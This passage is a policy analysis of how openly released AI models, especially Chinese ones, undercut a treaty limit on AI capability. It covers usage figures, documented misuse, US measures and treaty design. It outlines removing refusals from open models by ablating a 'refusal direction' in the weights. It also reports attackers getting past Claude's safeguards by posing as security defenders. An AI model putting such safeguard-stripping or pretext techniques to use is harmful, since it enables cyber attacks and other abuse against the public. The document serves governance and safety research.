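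The two governments could test the methods cheaply by each opening one old, unimportant data centre, fitting it with sensors and letting the other side's engineers try to fool them. Baker and colleagues recommend trials and deliberate attacks of this kind before anyone relies on the technology. A trial would also show whether a government was refusing because it wanted to protect secrets, which better devices could do, or because it objected to the limit itself.

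## What do openly released models do to a limit?

Inspectors who can count the chips in a data centre can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. An open-weight model is a set of files, which its developer can't control once others have copies. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Deliberate release spreads copies much further. By about the start of December 2026, more than 40 companies were offering one DeepSeek model through the marketplace OpenRouter, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. If Beijing ordered DeepSeek to withdraw that model, DeepSeek could switch off its own service but not the services those companies run.

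Everyone would keep the models that developers had openly released before a limit took effect. The minimum level of AI capability available under the limit would therefore depend on what people can do with those models' files.

### What can a recipient do?

Anyone with enough memory can run an open model privately. A model of 750 billion parameters, the size of Zhipu's recent ones, takes up 375 gigabytes if each parameter is compressed to 4 bits, which slightly lowers its quality. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so five could hold the model and eight would leave room for the data it processes as it runs. Eight cost about $240,000. A model of 32 billion parameters, compressed in the same way, needs 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card.

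The owner of a copy can also remove its safeguards. In a joint report on American use of Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) put the cost of doing this to a recent Zhipu model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Some methods need no training. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues fed harmful and harmless requests to 13 open models, including several of Alibaba's Qwen models, and averaged each model's internal state separately for each kind. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gave a direction r that the model used to represent refusal. They replaced each weight matrix W that writes to the internal state with W − r rᵀW, which removes W's output in that direction. The models mostly stopped refusing and lost little of their other ability.

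Further training can add skills with very little compute. In January 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues, a Stanford-led group, trained an open Qwen model of 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's score on 30 questions from an American school mathematics competition rose from 27 per cent to 50, and to 57 when the researchers also made it reason for longer before answering.

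At 40 per cent of the chips' maximum speed, that run used about 10^19 FLOP. Alibaba had used roughly 3.5 × 10^24 to train the original model, or 350,000 times as much. MIRI's draft treaty would allow up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models and leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so the Stanford run would have been within both limits. Thirty questions are a small test, and the training probably drew out mathematics the model had already learned. The same method almost certainly couldn't bring a 2024 model to the 2026 frontier. But the run shows that a threshold on new training doesn't count the compute already used to train the model a recipient starts with.

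Negotiators could also count the compute used to train the original model, but then any further training of that Qwen model would break a limit of 10^24 FLOP, even if a hospital only wanted to teach it medical vocabulary. Under the looser EU guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A treaty would need a rule between these two, perhaps a small compute allowance for modifying each model, along with tests of the result.

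Recipients can also use an open model for research. They can study how it works, train other models on its outputs, or have it write and run experiments, which would let a covert project manage with fewer experts.

### How far have Chinese models spread?

OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to the models they choose, publishes the most widely quoted figures on model use. The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled about 48 per cent of its traffic from 5 to 11 October, compared with 40.3 per cent for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined. DeepSeek alone had 24.5 per cent, and charged as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, while Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) puts the Chinese share at 53 per cent in the week ending 22 November,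 or 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens.

Chinese state media reported a much more lopsided split for the same October week. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) gives 86.74 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 18.97 trillion for American ones. Five models account for 94 per cent of the Chinese figure, so these totals probably include only the models at the top of the ranking. If so, they omit American usage further down the list.

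Even the better figures cover only one marketplace, OpenRouter. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, warned that its ranking does not represent the whole market, according to World Journal's *中國AI大模型海外周調用量 連續24周超越美國稱冠*. The ranking leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes the Chinese share look too high, and companies that run downloaded models on their own servers, which makes the share look too low. Uren (2026) writes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 per cent of American token requests on OpenRouter in August.

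The congressional investigation found that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them would take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would not include their use of these models.

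Cursor, a programming tool owned by SpaceX, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor is now considering phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". A US government website also used an Alibaba model to help visitors search proposed regulations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

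The evidence from developing countries is thinner. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions, but Microsoft sells competing products, and the estimate doesn't separate DeepSeek's free app from its downloadable weights. A clearer example is Sunflower, a pair of models for Ugandan languages that the non-profit Sunbird AI built on Qwen. Chinese state media, including Global Times in *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings*, also cite a weather-warning system used in more than 40 countries, but that system is delivered through the cloud and is little evidence of the spread of open language models.

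### What misuse has anyone documented?

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for testing computer defences, powered by a DeepSeek model. This is serious evidence of misuse, but it doesn't show that open weights made the attack possible. The attacker might have succeeded with a closed model, or paid a company to run the DeepSeek model.

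The best-documented harm from open weights is AI-generated imagery of child abuse, and the models used were not Chinese. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found about 20,000 AI-generated images posted in one month on a single dark-web forum for child abuse material, and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. Offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where no company could detect them.

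Attackers have misused closed American models too. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The group got around Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to do defensive security work. Anthropic then banned the accounts and warned the victims, which nobody could have done if the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines.

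Companies that run closed models can see misuse and publish what they find, but misuse of a private copy of an open model usually comes to light only if investigators recover the attacker's files. A count of known cases would therefore make open models look safer than they are.

Tests avoid this bias, but they measure what a model would do, not what criminals have done. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that DeepSeek's safeguards have done badly in CAISI's tests and that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. An attacker using such a model would have little need to remove its safeguards.

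The strongest evidence of future danger concerns cyber attacks. The House committees report that in September an American developer found Zhipu's newest open model about as good at building complete exploits on its own as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that China's open models can no longer be assumed to trail by six months in this field. But five months is close to six, and the finding comes from a competitor of Zhipu. More important for a limit, Anthropic's decision to withhold its model delayed public access to similar abilities by only about five months.

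### What has the United States done about it?

Washington has restricted what its own agencies use but has left private companies almost free to choose. The main measures up to early December 2026 are these:

- **Procurement bans.** The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, including other companies' products developed with its models. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the order to 26 June, while Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) dates it to 24 July. The department published it in October. Contractors that find such a product must report it within three business days. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued similar orders, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek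 AI* (2026).
- **A congressional inquiry.** The two House committees began investigating in April and published 12 recommendations on 20 November. They want to extend the ban on DeepSeek to all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, and to remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, as Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported. They also want public computing power for American open-weight models. None of this is law.
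- **A possible duty to disclose.** The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne, carrying a Reuters report, describes this as a way to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

The United States has no general ban on downloading Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese developers if they had stolen American technology through distillation, but it hadn't done so by late November. Zhipu's place on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist restricts what Americans can sell to the company but doesn't stop them from downloading its models.

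These measures address American dependence on Chinese suppliers. They would do little for an international limit, because even if no American company used a model, everyone else still could. Uren also finds the committees' account of the security risks vague, and notes that DoorDash already treats its models' outputs as untrusted. A company that runs a Chinese model on American servers does not have to send data to China, so the main remaining risks are hidden flaws in the model and dependence on its developer for the next version.

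### The dispute over open release

Open-weight models are often the only advanced AI that a university in Kampala or a small company in Lyon can afford to adapt. They also protect users from a provider that raises its prices or withdraws its service. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned from China, wherever they operated, and governments elsewhere could reasonably wonder whether their own companies might also lose access. Partly for this reason, France's Mistral offers European customers models they can run on their own machines.

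American companies make the same case. Nvidia, Meta and the start-up Reflection AI release open-weight models, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said excellent open-source models "should be used", according to Just Security. Another benefit is that independent researchers can use the weights to check a developer's safety claims. Arditi and colleagues could find the refusal direction only because they had this access.

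Chinese developers have said that openness attracts talent and that any advantage from secrecy is temporary. Openness also has commercial benefits. A company short of chips can win users abroad by letting others pay to run its models, and Nvidia sells more chips if many companies run their own models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which wide use of Chinese models helps developers improve them, which brings in more users. The House committees see this as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. Both accounts could be true, and a buyer in a poor country may still prefer depending on a free model to having no model.

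The main argument against open release is that it can't be undone. In 2023 Seger and colleagues argued that for some highly capable models the risks of release might outweigh the benefits, and that developers could get many of the benefits by giving selected researchers access. Kapoor and colleagues replied in 2024 that critics should measure the marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines and existing software. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department judged the evidence too weak to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring instead.

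Marginal risk is the right test for an open release, but the result changes as models improve. The first open model to reach a dangerous level of ability adds a great deal of risk, but by the tenth the added risk is very small. A model that can write exploits as well as Mythos Preview also needs a separate assessment from the models of 2024. Restrictions therefore make most sense for the first release at each new level of ability, and the evidence for them is now strongest in cyber security.

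### What would a treaty need?

A cap on training would not stop companies from publishing models they had already trained. If OpenAI released the weights of its best model a month into a freeze, every state, including non-parties, would have a frontier model at once. A treaty would therefore need a rule on release as well as training.

A limit on open release would be one of the easier rules to verify, because open releases are public. Evaluators would need to test each model as a recipient might use it, with the safeguards removed and some further training added. A model could pass such a test if it had never learned the dangerous material. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for small models, which then resisted attempts to teach them the subject with up to 300 million tokens. But such a model can still use dangerous information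 supplied in a prompt, and filtering would be harder for hacking, which overlaps with ordinary programming.

A release rule would have gaps. Thieves could publish stolen weights, so companies would need much better security. A single country outside the agreement could also release a model to the whole world, although members could forbid their cloud companies to host it. The rule would also restrict Chinese developers more than American ones, whose best models are already closed. In July, Beijing considered limiting foreign access to its strongest models, so it may not oppose a rule in principle, but it would probably want something in return. Developing countries would probably want something too, such as cheap access to models that members host.

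**A cut-off date** could deal with the models already in circulation. Anyone could keep and use a model released before the date, and a later one would need approval. Governments then wouldn't have to pursue millions of people over files that officials can't find. A future date would give developers a reason to publish everything they could before it, so negotiators could choose one that had already passed when they announced it. Inspectors would also have to tell new models from old ones that had been renamed or adapted. Comparing the weights would often work, because light further training leaves most of them nearly unchanged, but it wouldn't work for a new model trained on an old one's outputs.

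Limits on chips could reduce the use of open models but not stop it. A server with eight H100s is below the MIRI draft treaty's threshold of 16 and could run a model of 750 billion parameters. If that server produced 2,000 tokens a second and each AI agent needed 50, it could run 40 agents at once. Running 1,000 agents would take 25 servers, or 200 H100s, which the treaty would require their owner to declare. Governments could also make cloud companies check who rents that much capacity and what they run on it. Such rules could prevent a large automated attack or research project, but a criminal with one server could still use the best openly released model.
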